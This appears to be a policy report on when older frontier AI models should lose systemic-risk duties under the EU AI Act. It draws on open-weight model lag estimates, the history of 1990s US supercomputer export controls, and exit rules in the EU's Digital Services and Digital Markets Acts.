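| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
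| Epoch AI | General ability on consumer hardware, August 2025 | A year or less |

The CAISI figure is the time between the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and the release of GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar to GPT-5.2 overall. AISI's result is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's later cyber figure is at the long end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so the two results do not show that the delay has grown again.

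A model can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much less capable. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the level of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In its full report, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The delay is the relevant figure for a provider that wants its old model released from duties, because it shows when others reached that model's level. The difference in ability matters more to defenders who rely on having a better model than the attackers.

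The figures for consumer hardware are older and come from an August 2025 Epoch AI analysis, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. It found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI cautioned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. If the estimate still holds, a home computer could match GPT-5.1 on such tests between May and November 2026.

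### Time to adapt

The months before a capability spreads give defenders a chance to prepare. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this limited period an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. NTIA had earlier recommended that the US government measure the same interval, which it called the "policymaking runway".

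Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. A government can follow the frontier by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But a fixed capability gets cheaper to develop every year, so watching those companies is soon not enough to control it. Toner compares this to a world where each advance in nuclear technology reduced the uranium needed for a bomb, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

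*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving up passwords. A company can respond without changing any AI model. It can make the attempt harder by hiding its staff's contact details, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones.

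Many defences take longer than four to seven months to put in place. Toner suggests teaching the operators of power and water systems about new threats, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines, and some of these measures would take years. The period also begins only when someone notices the capability. Toner proposes starting it earlier, through better forecasts of what models will soon do, and ending it later, through modest delays before developers publish open equivalents. Toner warns that it could still be too short if several threats arrive at once or if a new technique suddenly improves models that people have already downloaded.

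Between November 2025 and April 2026, GPT-5.1 was behind the frontier, but its safeguards still helped prevent people from misusing its abilities. If the regulator had lifted the model's duties because newer models had overtaken it, defenders would have had less time. Duties on a closed model are most useful before a comparable open-weight model appears, and they lose much of their value afterwards.

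### Whether better models can protect people

Leading developers could use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues add that when performance nears a ceiling and the leader's model is hardly better than an attacker's, a large company could still run far more copies than the attacker could.

How well the method works depends on the field and the attacker. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it would work well in biology, because even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A criminal group may be years behind the leading company, while a hostile state could be close behind. Someone also has to deploy the defence, which may require access to private networks or messages.

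People who publish open-weight models argue that openness also helps defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

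### Software flaws as a test

Software is a good place to check whether defence keeps up, because people record flaws and fixes. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of marginal risk on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a surge in publicly disclosed flaws after Mythos and signs that AI was finding them at scale. So the assumption about access has held up fairly well.

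The second has not done as well. Recorded security flaws in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would mean the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

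Finding a software flaw is now much quicker than fixing it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% therefore have a recorded fix, though that share will probably rise because many of the reports are recent.

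Security fixes can help attackers. Developers of the Firefox web browser publish code changes before the finished update reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Defenders against this kind of attack have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, not the four to seven months that separate open and closed models.

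The experiment does not show that GLM-5.3 could have found the flaws unaided, because each fix indicated where to look. It also does not show that a downloadable model can reproduce what Mythos Preview found. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. Both Opus models came before the April jump, so an attacker with GLM-5.2 would probably have missed many of the flaws that Mythos Preview could find. Defenders with Mythos Preview had a head start in finding flaws but lost much of it while waiting for repairs.

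### When availability supports release, and when it supports wider controls

Wide availability is a good reason to end a provider's duties if people can already get the same dangerous help, for about the same money and effort, from downloadable models whose copies nobody can withdraw. The regulator would have to confirm this for each serious threat and judge that the few attempts the provider's safeguards still prevent would be tolerable if they went ahead, because the possible harm is limited or defences have improved enough. The duty to protect a model from theft is the easiest to give up, since thieves gain little from stealing what they can download. The EU's *Code of Practice* already waives this duty when the downloadable model is more capable.

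If the only substitutes are closed models, the wide availability of a capability is a reason to keep the duties on all of them. The regulator can still prevent the harm by holding every provider to the same duties, and would cause it by exempting providers one after another.

The hardest case is a capability that could kill many people, that defenders cannot easily counter, and that is about to spread. Pilz and colleagues want governments to restrict such capabilities early. NTIA agrees that limits on open-weight models work best if they are imposed before any such model has the capability, although in 2024 it saw too little evidence to recommend limits. Once copies are circulating, controls would have to cover ever smaller developers and eventually individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*,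 an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Once an AI model is public, its use does not depend on any input that is as easy to control.

Once the same capabilities are widely available, wider controls have to apply to something other than the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and governments can restrict laboratory equipment. For sexual images made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues think it is no longer feasible to stop the image models from spreading, but that platforms and police can act against versions built for abuse and against the images themselves.

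GPT-5.1 meets some of the conditions for losing systemic-risk status. Open-weight models have passed it in general ability, and GLM-5.2 matches a later, stronger closed model on narrow cyber tasks, so GPT-5.1's safeguards against hacking probably prevent little now. Biology is less certain. GLM-5.2 refuses fewer sensitive questions than the US models in CAISI's comparison, but that does not mean its answers work.

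## Export controls that lapsed as technology spread

In the 1990s, the US government required companies to get a licence to sell the fastest computers to countries such as China and Russia. It defined these computers by a speed threshold, which it raised repeatedly as chips improved and ordinary products reached it. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold between early 1994 and early 2002, and machines that had once counted as supercomputers lost their controlled status.

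Officials who set export controls on computers faced much the same question as a regulator with an ageing AI model, because a computer keeps its speed when a faster one comes out. The record is detailed because Congress's auditors examined several of the changes to the controls.

### How officials measured a supercomputer

The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to control exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts that for seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. This was close to a rule based on rank. Manufacturers complained that decisions seemed arbitrary, partly because the governments did not publish the terms. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a fixed threshold.

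The threshold was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware without running any software, mainly using the speed of different kinds of operation and the length of the numbers it could handle. MTOPS therefore had the same attraction as training compute in the AI Act, since anyone with the specifications could work out whether a machine exceeded the threshold. But MTOPS measured how many operations a machine could perform per second, whereas training compute is the total number used to train a model.

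Both measures are also imperfect guides to performance, since two machines with the same rating could perform very differently on the same task. MTOPS ratings covered only one computer at a time, which became a serious problem once people learned to link cheap computers into clusters.

### Seven increases in eight years

From 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell high-performance computers to close allies in tier 1 without a licence, but almost none to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea. The main disputes concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the changes to these controls.

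| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onward are for tier 3 countries. Until 2000 they applied only to civilian buyers in those countries, and military buyers faced a lower threshold, which began at 2,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) confirms the increase to 28,000 MTOPS and adds that the August 2000 changes took full effect only after a waiting period set by Congress.

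The 1996 threshold lasted three and a half years, and then the government raised it five times in two and a half years. Goodman and colleagues had written in 1995 that officials tended to put off reviews until pressure from industry built up, and that companies were subject to outdated thresholds in the meantime.

By 2004, most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules. The government still controlled the fastest computers. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, approved replacing MTOPS with a new measure counted in trillions of operations per second.

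### What became of the released machines

Once a machine fell below the threshold, companies could generally sell it to a tier 3 country without a licence. Officials approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997, after the 1996 change, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

Sellers still had to check that the buyer was not a military or weapons organisation, and to keep records of exports above 2,000 MTOPS. They were often badly placed to judge the buyer. In China, for instance, only the US government might have the information needed to tell a civilian buyer from a military one. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to illegally sending 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

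Congress responded by adding requirements back. From 1998, sellers had to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. Officials also had to inspect every such machine after delivery. These visits usually confirmed where a computer was, but not what its owner did with it. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some were for computers no longer advanced enough to fall under the controls. The backlog supports the argument that supervising old technology can use up resources needed to supervise newer technology.

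There is little evidence on whether the released machines did any harm. *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), a hearing record from the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, includes GAO's finding that China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997, more than any other tier 3 country. GAO did not examine how the buyers used them. The history therefore shows how a government released a technology, but not whether doing so was safe.

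### A lower limit and an upper limit

Goodman and colleagues wrote their study for the Commerce and Defense Departments while officials were preparing the 1996 change. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three conditions hold: some important military task requires a very powerful computer, some country of concern could carry out that task if it had one, and the US government can keep that country from getting one.

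From these conditions they derived a range for the threshold. The lower limit is the performance of the best machine the government can no longer control, or of the best machine countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. To judge whether the government could control a machine, they considered its size and price, how many units the maker had sold and through how many dealers, and how easily owners could upgrade it. They assumed a machine escaped control two years after its launch.

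Military needs set the upper limit. For each task, the researchers asked people who did the work how small a computer could be and still do it usefully. Speed often mattered, since a decoded message may be worthless if it comes a week late. The upper limit is the lowest of these requirements that is still above the lower limit. If the government sets the threshold any higher, it stops restricting computers that can do a task it could still have kept out of reach.

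The lower limit was estimated at about 4,200 MTOPS for mid-1995 and was expected to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. Important military tasks clustered starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and again starting at about 10,000. This gave the government four options.

| Threshold (MTOPS) | Further military tasks given up | Assessment in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Almost none | Out of date in 1996 or 1997 |
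| 5,000–7,000 | Very few | Viable through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Development of acoustic sensors, radar imaging, infrared tracking from ships | Little reason to choose it |
| 10,000–15,000 | Military weather forecasting, drones, simulation of nuclear blasts | A significant and unnecessary loss |

In 1995, the government could still have controlled exports of a computer rated at 6,000 MTOPS. Requiring a licence would have prevented very little, though, because computers whose export nobody could control were already good enough for almost every military task the 6,000-MTOPS machine could do.

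A computer rated at 7,500 MTOPS could do some of the military tasks that clustered above 7,000. In 1995 and 1996 it was also well above the lower limit, so controlling its export made sense. The lower limit was due to rise to 7,600 in 1997. The computer could still do the same military work, but by then a foreign buyer could get the same power some other way.

Under this test, a machine is released from export controls because the controls no longer work, even if it is as useful to an enemy as before. Goodman and colleagues accepted this, writing that the inability to deny adversaries such computing power "must be recognized as a fact of life".

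The result depends heavily on the two-year assumption. If machines became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would already have been going out of date in 1996. Better algorithms can also close the range from above by letting people do the same task on a smaller computer. If the lower limit rises above the requirements of every important task, no threshold is worth having.

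Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because it had become hard to find tasks that strongly met all three conditions.

### The auditors' criticism and the government's reply

In 1998, GAO criticised the evidence behind the 1995 study by Goodman and colleagues. They had concluded, without empirical support, that nobody could control machines up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS, and that by 1997 the same would be true of machines at about 7,000. They had not estimated what control would cost. They thought machines might become too numerous to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. They also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines, although the government had asked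 them to. The lead author said the government's data were not good enough.

GAO also found that subsidiaries of US companies, which had to follow US rules, dominated the foreign market, and that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sellers without restrictions. A product can be common and still be hard for a particular buyer to get. Similarly, a dangerous capability is not widely available just because ten closed AI models with good safeguards have it.

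The Commerce Department replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War". It said computers were changing quickly, were widely available and hard to control, and had limited national security uses. In its testimony, GAO accepted that control had become more difficult, but pointed out that the threats had changed but not gone away.

By the time of the last increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, the law required the president to address three matters when raising the threshold:

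- how far other countries could supply machines between the old and new thresholds
- all the significant military uses of those machines
- the effect of those uses on national security

In *Export Controls* (2001), GAO had already found the January 2001 increase poorly justified. In *Export Controls* (2002), it concluded that the president's report on the latest increase did not adequately address any of the three.

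The claim about supply came from industry, which had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. A market research firm recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

The Defense Department's own information showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of its military computing needs. The president's report contained little about which of those uses other countries could pursue under the higher threshold. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the threshold on the market and on what the administration believed it could control.

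Commerce replied that its review had been thorough and that the three questions in the law did not account for clustering. It quoted GAO's finding from 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective because countries could link many smaller ones. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but thought the conclusion was right. It said that most weapons design work could run on uncontrolled computers, if slightly more slowly. GAO responded by citing an October 2001 Defense Department study, which had found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single powerful machines.

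Both sides were partly right. The forecast was wrong about 2002, and waiting a year or two would have done industry little harm. Companies applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS in 2001, and officials approved all but one. But the trend was real. By 2004, sixteen of the faster desktop computers had a combined rating of about 190,000 MTOPS, although linking them would have lost some of that power.

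More worryingly, Congress had written the right questions into law and still did not get proper answers. Counting the products on sale is fairly easy, but finding out what a released machine could do for a weapons programme takes much more work, and officials repeatedly raised the threshold without doing that work.

### The 2025 rule on AI model weights

The United States applied similar ideas to AI in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule. Among other things, the rule would have restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the rule's threshold as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the AI Act's. It cites estimates that in April 2025 two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and about 30 exceeded 10^25.

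The rule did not control open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the lower limit for control rose as open-weight models improved, much as it rose with the best uncontrollable computer in the 1995 study. For example, the rule would at first have covered a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If another developer had then published the weights of a more powerful model, the closed model would have become exempt without anyone raising the threshold.

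This approach avoids one of the faults GAO found, because a regulator can test a published model instead of relying on a forecast. But it compares only overall power, so it could miss a closed model that leads in one dangerous field.

The outcome also depends on how the regulator measures a model's power. An efficient open model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro can match a closed one on test scores with far less training compute.

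The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so nobody found out how the exemption would work in practice.

### What carries over to systemic-risk status

The lower limit is a poor guide for closed AI models. Export controls are meant to keep a technology from particular buyers, so they fail once those buyers can get it elsewhere. The AI Act places duties on a provider, and the European Commission can enforce them no matter how many rival models exist. OpenAI can report serious incidents involving GPT-5.1 just as easily whether there are two similar models or fifty. If similar models are widely available, though, a duty may be hardly worth imposing.

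Open-weight models are closer to computers that a company has already sold. The provider cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, so some duties lose much of their effect at release. The reasoning behind the lower limit therefore fits these models better.

The upper limit is more useful. Before removing systemic-risk status from a class of older models, a regulator could list the harmful tasks that matter most and estimate how capable a model must be to help with each. Goodman and colleagues recommended keeping such a list for computers, and deleting a task only when someone could show that computers whose export could not be controlled were good enough for it. They thought it reasonable for those who wanted looser controls to bear part of the cost of proving this. Article 51(3) of the AI Act does not expressly require the Commission to make this kind of assessment when it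 raises the compute threshold, so the Commission could repeat the omission that GAO criticised.

Upgrades are a problem for both computers and AI models. Owners could add processors to some computers without the maker's knowledge, and GAO reported a proposal to assess each machine at the highest performance it could reach rather than as sold. The equivalent for an old AI model would be to test it with the best current tools and a large token budget before ending its provider's duties.

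In the United States, the threshold determined which sales needed a licence, so each increase removed the licence requirement for every machine below the new threshold, at least for ordinary buyers. Raising the AI Act's threshold would remove only the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

US officials could let a university buy a computer without a licence and still require one for a weapons laboratory. Systemic-risk status does not distinguish between users, so if a model lost it, the Article 55 duties would end for everyone's use of the model at once. Removing the status by mistake would therefore affect more users, but the mistake would be easier to correct for a closed model, because the provider would still be running it and the Commission could designate it again if it met the criteria. The United States needed two years of negotiations to get the IBM computers out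 of the Russian weapons laboratory, and even then they went to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

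## Sunset clauses and fixed review periods

US officials raised the computer threshold when industry pressed them, not on a schedule. A date set in law would mean the regulator no longer chose when to act. It would also determine what happens to an old AI model if nobody acts, which may often happen because a regulator with few staff will be busy with new models.

When a sunset or review date arrives, the regulator still has to decide which test from the earlier sections to use, and so whether to judge the model by its rank, its absolute capability or the substitutes people can download.

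### Four designs

Under a sunset clause, a model's systemic-risk status ends on a set date unless the regulator renews it. With a fixed review period, the status continues, but the regulator must re-examine it at set intervals. With review on request, the regulator re-examines the status only if the provider asks, which is roughly how the AI Act treats designated models. Under a measured exit, the status ends once a condition has held for a set time, such as the model being more than 14 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index for a year.

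| Design | If nobody acts | Who must produce evidence | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Status ends | Regulator | Releasing a dangerous model |
| Fixed review period | Status continues | Regulator | Burdening a harmless model |
| Review on request | Status continues | Provider | Burdening a harmless model |
| Measured exit | Status ends if the condition has held | Whoever takes the measurement | Depends on how well the condition tracks danger |

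Expiry dates are common in safety law, but they usually apply to permissions. The EU, for instance, approves a new pesticide ingredient for at most ten years. A manufacturer that wants to keep selling it must submit data, so the expiry date helps the regulator. When systemic-risk status expires, however, the provider is released from a set of duties. The provider holds most of the evidence and benefits if the regulator fails to renew the status in time. Lawmakers could correct for this by requiring the provider to submit new test results some months before the expiry date, and by keeping the status in place until it does.

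Review on request gives the work to the company, which has the best information and a motive to share it. But the company chooses what to share, and will prefer tests it expects to go well. A small developer that gives its model away may never apply, even if the model is harmless, because applying costs money and brings in no revenue.

### The case for a deadline

Regulators often leave old decisions alone until someone complains. The Commission has released one service from designation under each of its two main laws on large platforms, both times after the company asked.

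The evidence behind a decision also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues think audit findings can become misleading within weeks, and an old model can gain abilities from new tools. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the American law professor Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because lawmakers can act early and decide again once they know more. This reasoning fits AI fairly well, although a regulator needs much less agreement to renew one model's status than a parliament needs to renew a law.

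Companies also like to know how long a duty will last. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain that specific rules give AI developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, but can quickly become outdated. An end date is a very specific rule. A provider that knows its duties will end in March can plan staffing, prices and the model's retirement around that date.

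Predictability seems the weakest of these arguments. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and moving towards specific rules over time, partly because they assume frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. If they are right, the large companies that have most of the models in this class do not need a guaranteed end date. The same reasoning suggests that regulators should begin with reviews and consider automatic expiry only when they understand older models better.

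### What a date cannot do

A model doesn't become less dangerous because a set period has ended. If it can help a novice make a virus on 31 December, it can still do so on 1 January. A fixed period also can't account for how much the time before a model is overtaken varies. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year, so a 12-month sunset would have expired just after newer models overtook it. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5.1 within five days, so the same sunset would have kept GPT-5.1's duties in place for almost another year.

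Reviewers can also run out of time. In 2022 the European Commission extended its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by a year because the EU's food safety agency had not finished its assessment. An extension like this avoids an accidental lapse, but a sunset clause that is automatically extended whenever the regulator is late works as a fixed review period.

Without such an extension, a status can lapse even though nobody decided to end it. Three US surveillance powers expired in March 2020 because Congress had not agreed to renew them. Everyone involved knew about that lapse, but an AI model's status could end unnoticed, particularly since the Commission has published no list of the models that have it. A regulator that used sunset clauses would at least need to announce each expiry in advance, so that researchers and other governments could object.

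Rebecca Kysar, another American law professor, argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that expiry dates also give interest groups a reason to lobby each time a law comes up for renewal, and lawmakers a reason to collect their contributions. The Commission does not depend on campaign contributions, so her second point does not apply to it. But AI companies would still be able to lobby it every year, and the people the duties protect have no comparable organisation.

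Finally, a provider could time its decisions around the expiry date, for example by holding back a price cut or a new set of tools until the status had lapsed. Lawmakers could respond by reconsidering the status after any substantial change to the model, much as the AI Act requires a new notification when there is a change in the facts behind an accepted rebuttal.

### Exit rules in other EU laws

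The EU already uses several of these designs for large companies.

| Law | Who has the status | When someone must check | How the status ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Services publish user numbers every six months | The Commission must end it after an uninterrupted year below 45 million |
| Digital Markets Act | "Gatekeepers", for each listed service | At least every three years, and at any time on request or on the Commission's initiative | The Commission amends or repeals its decision |
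| Electronic Communications Code | Telecoms companies with significant market power | Within five years, or six in exceptional cases | The national regulator withdraws the duties after a notice period |
| AI Act | Designated models | No fixed date, but the provider may ask after six months | Not specified |

In finance, the Financial Stability Board, an international body, updates its list of globally systemic banks every year.

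The Digital Services Act comes closest to an exit based on measurement. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints Article 33, under which the Commission "shall terminate" a designation once the service has spent a full year below the threshold. The Commission has no choice about the outcome, but the designation ends only when it takes a decision.

A service must stay below the user threshold for an uninterrupted year before it leaves the class, which stops services from repeatedly moving in and out. The European Commission lists the game platform Roblox with 46.6 million monthly users and the pornography site XNXX with 45 million, so a slow month could take either below the threshold. An AI model close to a limit on a benchmark index would have the same problem.

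Companies can still dispute how a numerical condition is measured. The online shop Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business as a whole, well above the threshold, but only 26.8 million for content from third parties, well below it. Zalando challenged its designation in court, and the EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025.

The bigger difficulty for AI is finding a number that measures the risk. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on large platforms because of their reach, which the number of users measures fairly directly. No single number does this for a model that could help with a cyberattack. A dangerous model could lose systemic-risk status under a rule based on rank, while hardly any model would lose it under a rule based on capability, because old models keep their abilities.

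Telecoms law has a review method that would suit AI. National regulators decide whether a company has enough market power to need special duties, such as opening its network to competitors. When they repeat the analysis, they consider how the market would work without those duties. A company therefore cannot escape its duties by pointing to healthy competition that depends on them. A regulator could review an old AI model in the same way, by asking what people could do with it if the provider stopped testing it and blocking misuse.

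### Stripchat and the end of a designation

Stripchat, a pornographic live-streaming site, is the only service to have lost its designation under the Digital Services Act so far. The European Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*, Stripchat asked for this, and the Commission then assessed its user numbers. The extra duties ended four months after the decision, in late September.

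Even after Stripchat lost its designation, the Commission could pursue it for what it had done while designated. The Commission opened proceedings against the site over the protection of children on the day it ended the designation, and it issued preliminary findings in March 2026. Stripchat also still has the general duties that apply to every platform, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* notes. Lawmakers could copy both features for AI models, so that a provider that had neglected its duties would gain less from waiting for the status to end.

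Such exits are rare. The Commission's list of November 2026 contains 29 services, including Stripchat. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) says the Commission made more designations than it had expected before the law was passed. Popular platforms tend to stay popular, but AI models fall behind within months, so a similar rule for models would be used far more often.

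The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. That designation applies to the service, so OpenAI would still have the duties that come with running ChatGPT even if GPT-5.1 lost its systemic-risk status.

### How Facebook Marketplace stopped being a gatekeeper service

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. Under Article 4, the Commission can reconsider a gatekeeper's designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or if the decision was based on incorrect information. It must also review every gatekeeper at least once every three years, and the duties continue during the review.

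In September 2023 the European Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper and included Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people buy and sell goods, in the designation. The law presumes that a service is an important route to customers if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. On 5 March 2024 Meta asked the Commission to remove Marketplace from the designation, saying it had removed business users and now limited the service to sales between consumers. The Commission agreed on 23 April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

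The Commission took 414 days to review Meta's request. Gatekeepers have six months to comply after a designation, and Meta made its request in the same week that its duties for Marketplace began. Those duties applied throughout the review.

Hirst (2025), writing for the news service MLex, reports that Meta removed more than 150,000 sellers in the EU from Marketplace shortly before it made the request. This may be acceptable under a law about dependence on powerful platforms, since businesses that have left Marketplace no longer depend on it. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, and an AI provider could move its customers to a newer model before asking the Commission to reassess the old one. The old model would then reach fewer people but remain just as capable.

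In June 2026 the General Court annulled the original designation of Marketplace but upheld that of Messenger, Meta's chat service. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), the Commission had found Meta's arguments too weak to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission applies the same standard to AI providers that contest a classification. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta wins Marketplace DMA challenge* (2026) reports that the court ruled against the Commission because it had relied on data from three past years and disregarded changes that Meta made in July 2023. The judgment concerns a different law, but it suggests that the Commission takes a legal risk if it relies on older facts that satisfy a presumption and ignores recent ones.

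The case also shows how long it can take to correct an unjustified burden. Meta waited 19 months for the Commission to remove Marketplace, and almost three years for the court to rule that it should not have been included on that evidence.

The fixed reviews have provided less evidence so far. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers publish updated reports on DMA compliance* (2026) lists six companies that the Commission designated as gatekeepers in September 2023, so their first three-year reviews were due in September 2026. A search in December 2026 found no published results. The companies remain gatekeepers even if the Commission misses the deadline.

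A fixed deadline still helps a company when the regulator misses it, because EU law allows companies to sue an institution that fails to act when it has a duty to. The Digital Markets Act creates such a duty by stating that the Commission "shall" review gatekeepers. Under the AI Act, the Commission only "may decide" to reassess a model, so a provider would have a much weaker case.

### Reviewing the threshold instead of the model

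Reviewing one model's status is different from reviewing the rule that decides which models have it, and the two reviews can follow separate schedules. Under the Digital Markets Act, for instance, the Commission reviews each gatekeeper at least every three years and must also report on the law itself every three years, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*.

The Digital Services Act sets its threshold at 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU population, and the European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, so the Commission did not change the threshold. In a review required by the law, it also concluded that the threshold still covered the right services. In neither case did the Commission assess whether a particular platform should keep its designation.

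The AI Act sets a time limit on the Commission's power to change the compute threshold, but not on any model's systemic-risk status. Article 97 grants this power for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

California has chosen annual reviews for the definitions in SB 53, a 2025 state law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law still defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

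*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent developments and recommend whether to update these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The first definition is meant to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This standard is based on rank, so it points towards raising the threshold as training runs grow.

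The department must also consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of universities, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

Training compute is a simple measure and is known early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Test results would be easier for them to check, but they arrive late. The list has no separate question about what older models can still do.

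The first report is not due until 1 January 2027, and the State of California's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must adopt any change. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so a change that the department recommends in January 2027 would probably not apply before 2028.

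California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a board's approval, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Amendments replaced that power with annual recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This kept elected lawmakers in control of who has duties but made updates slower.

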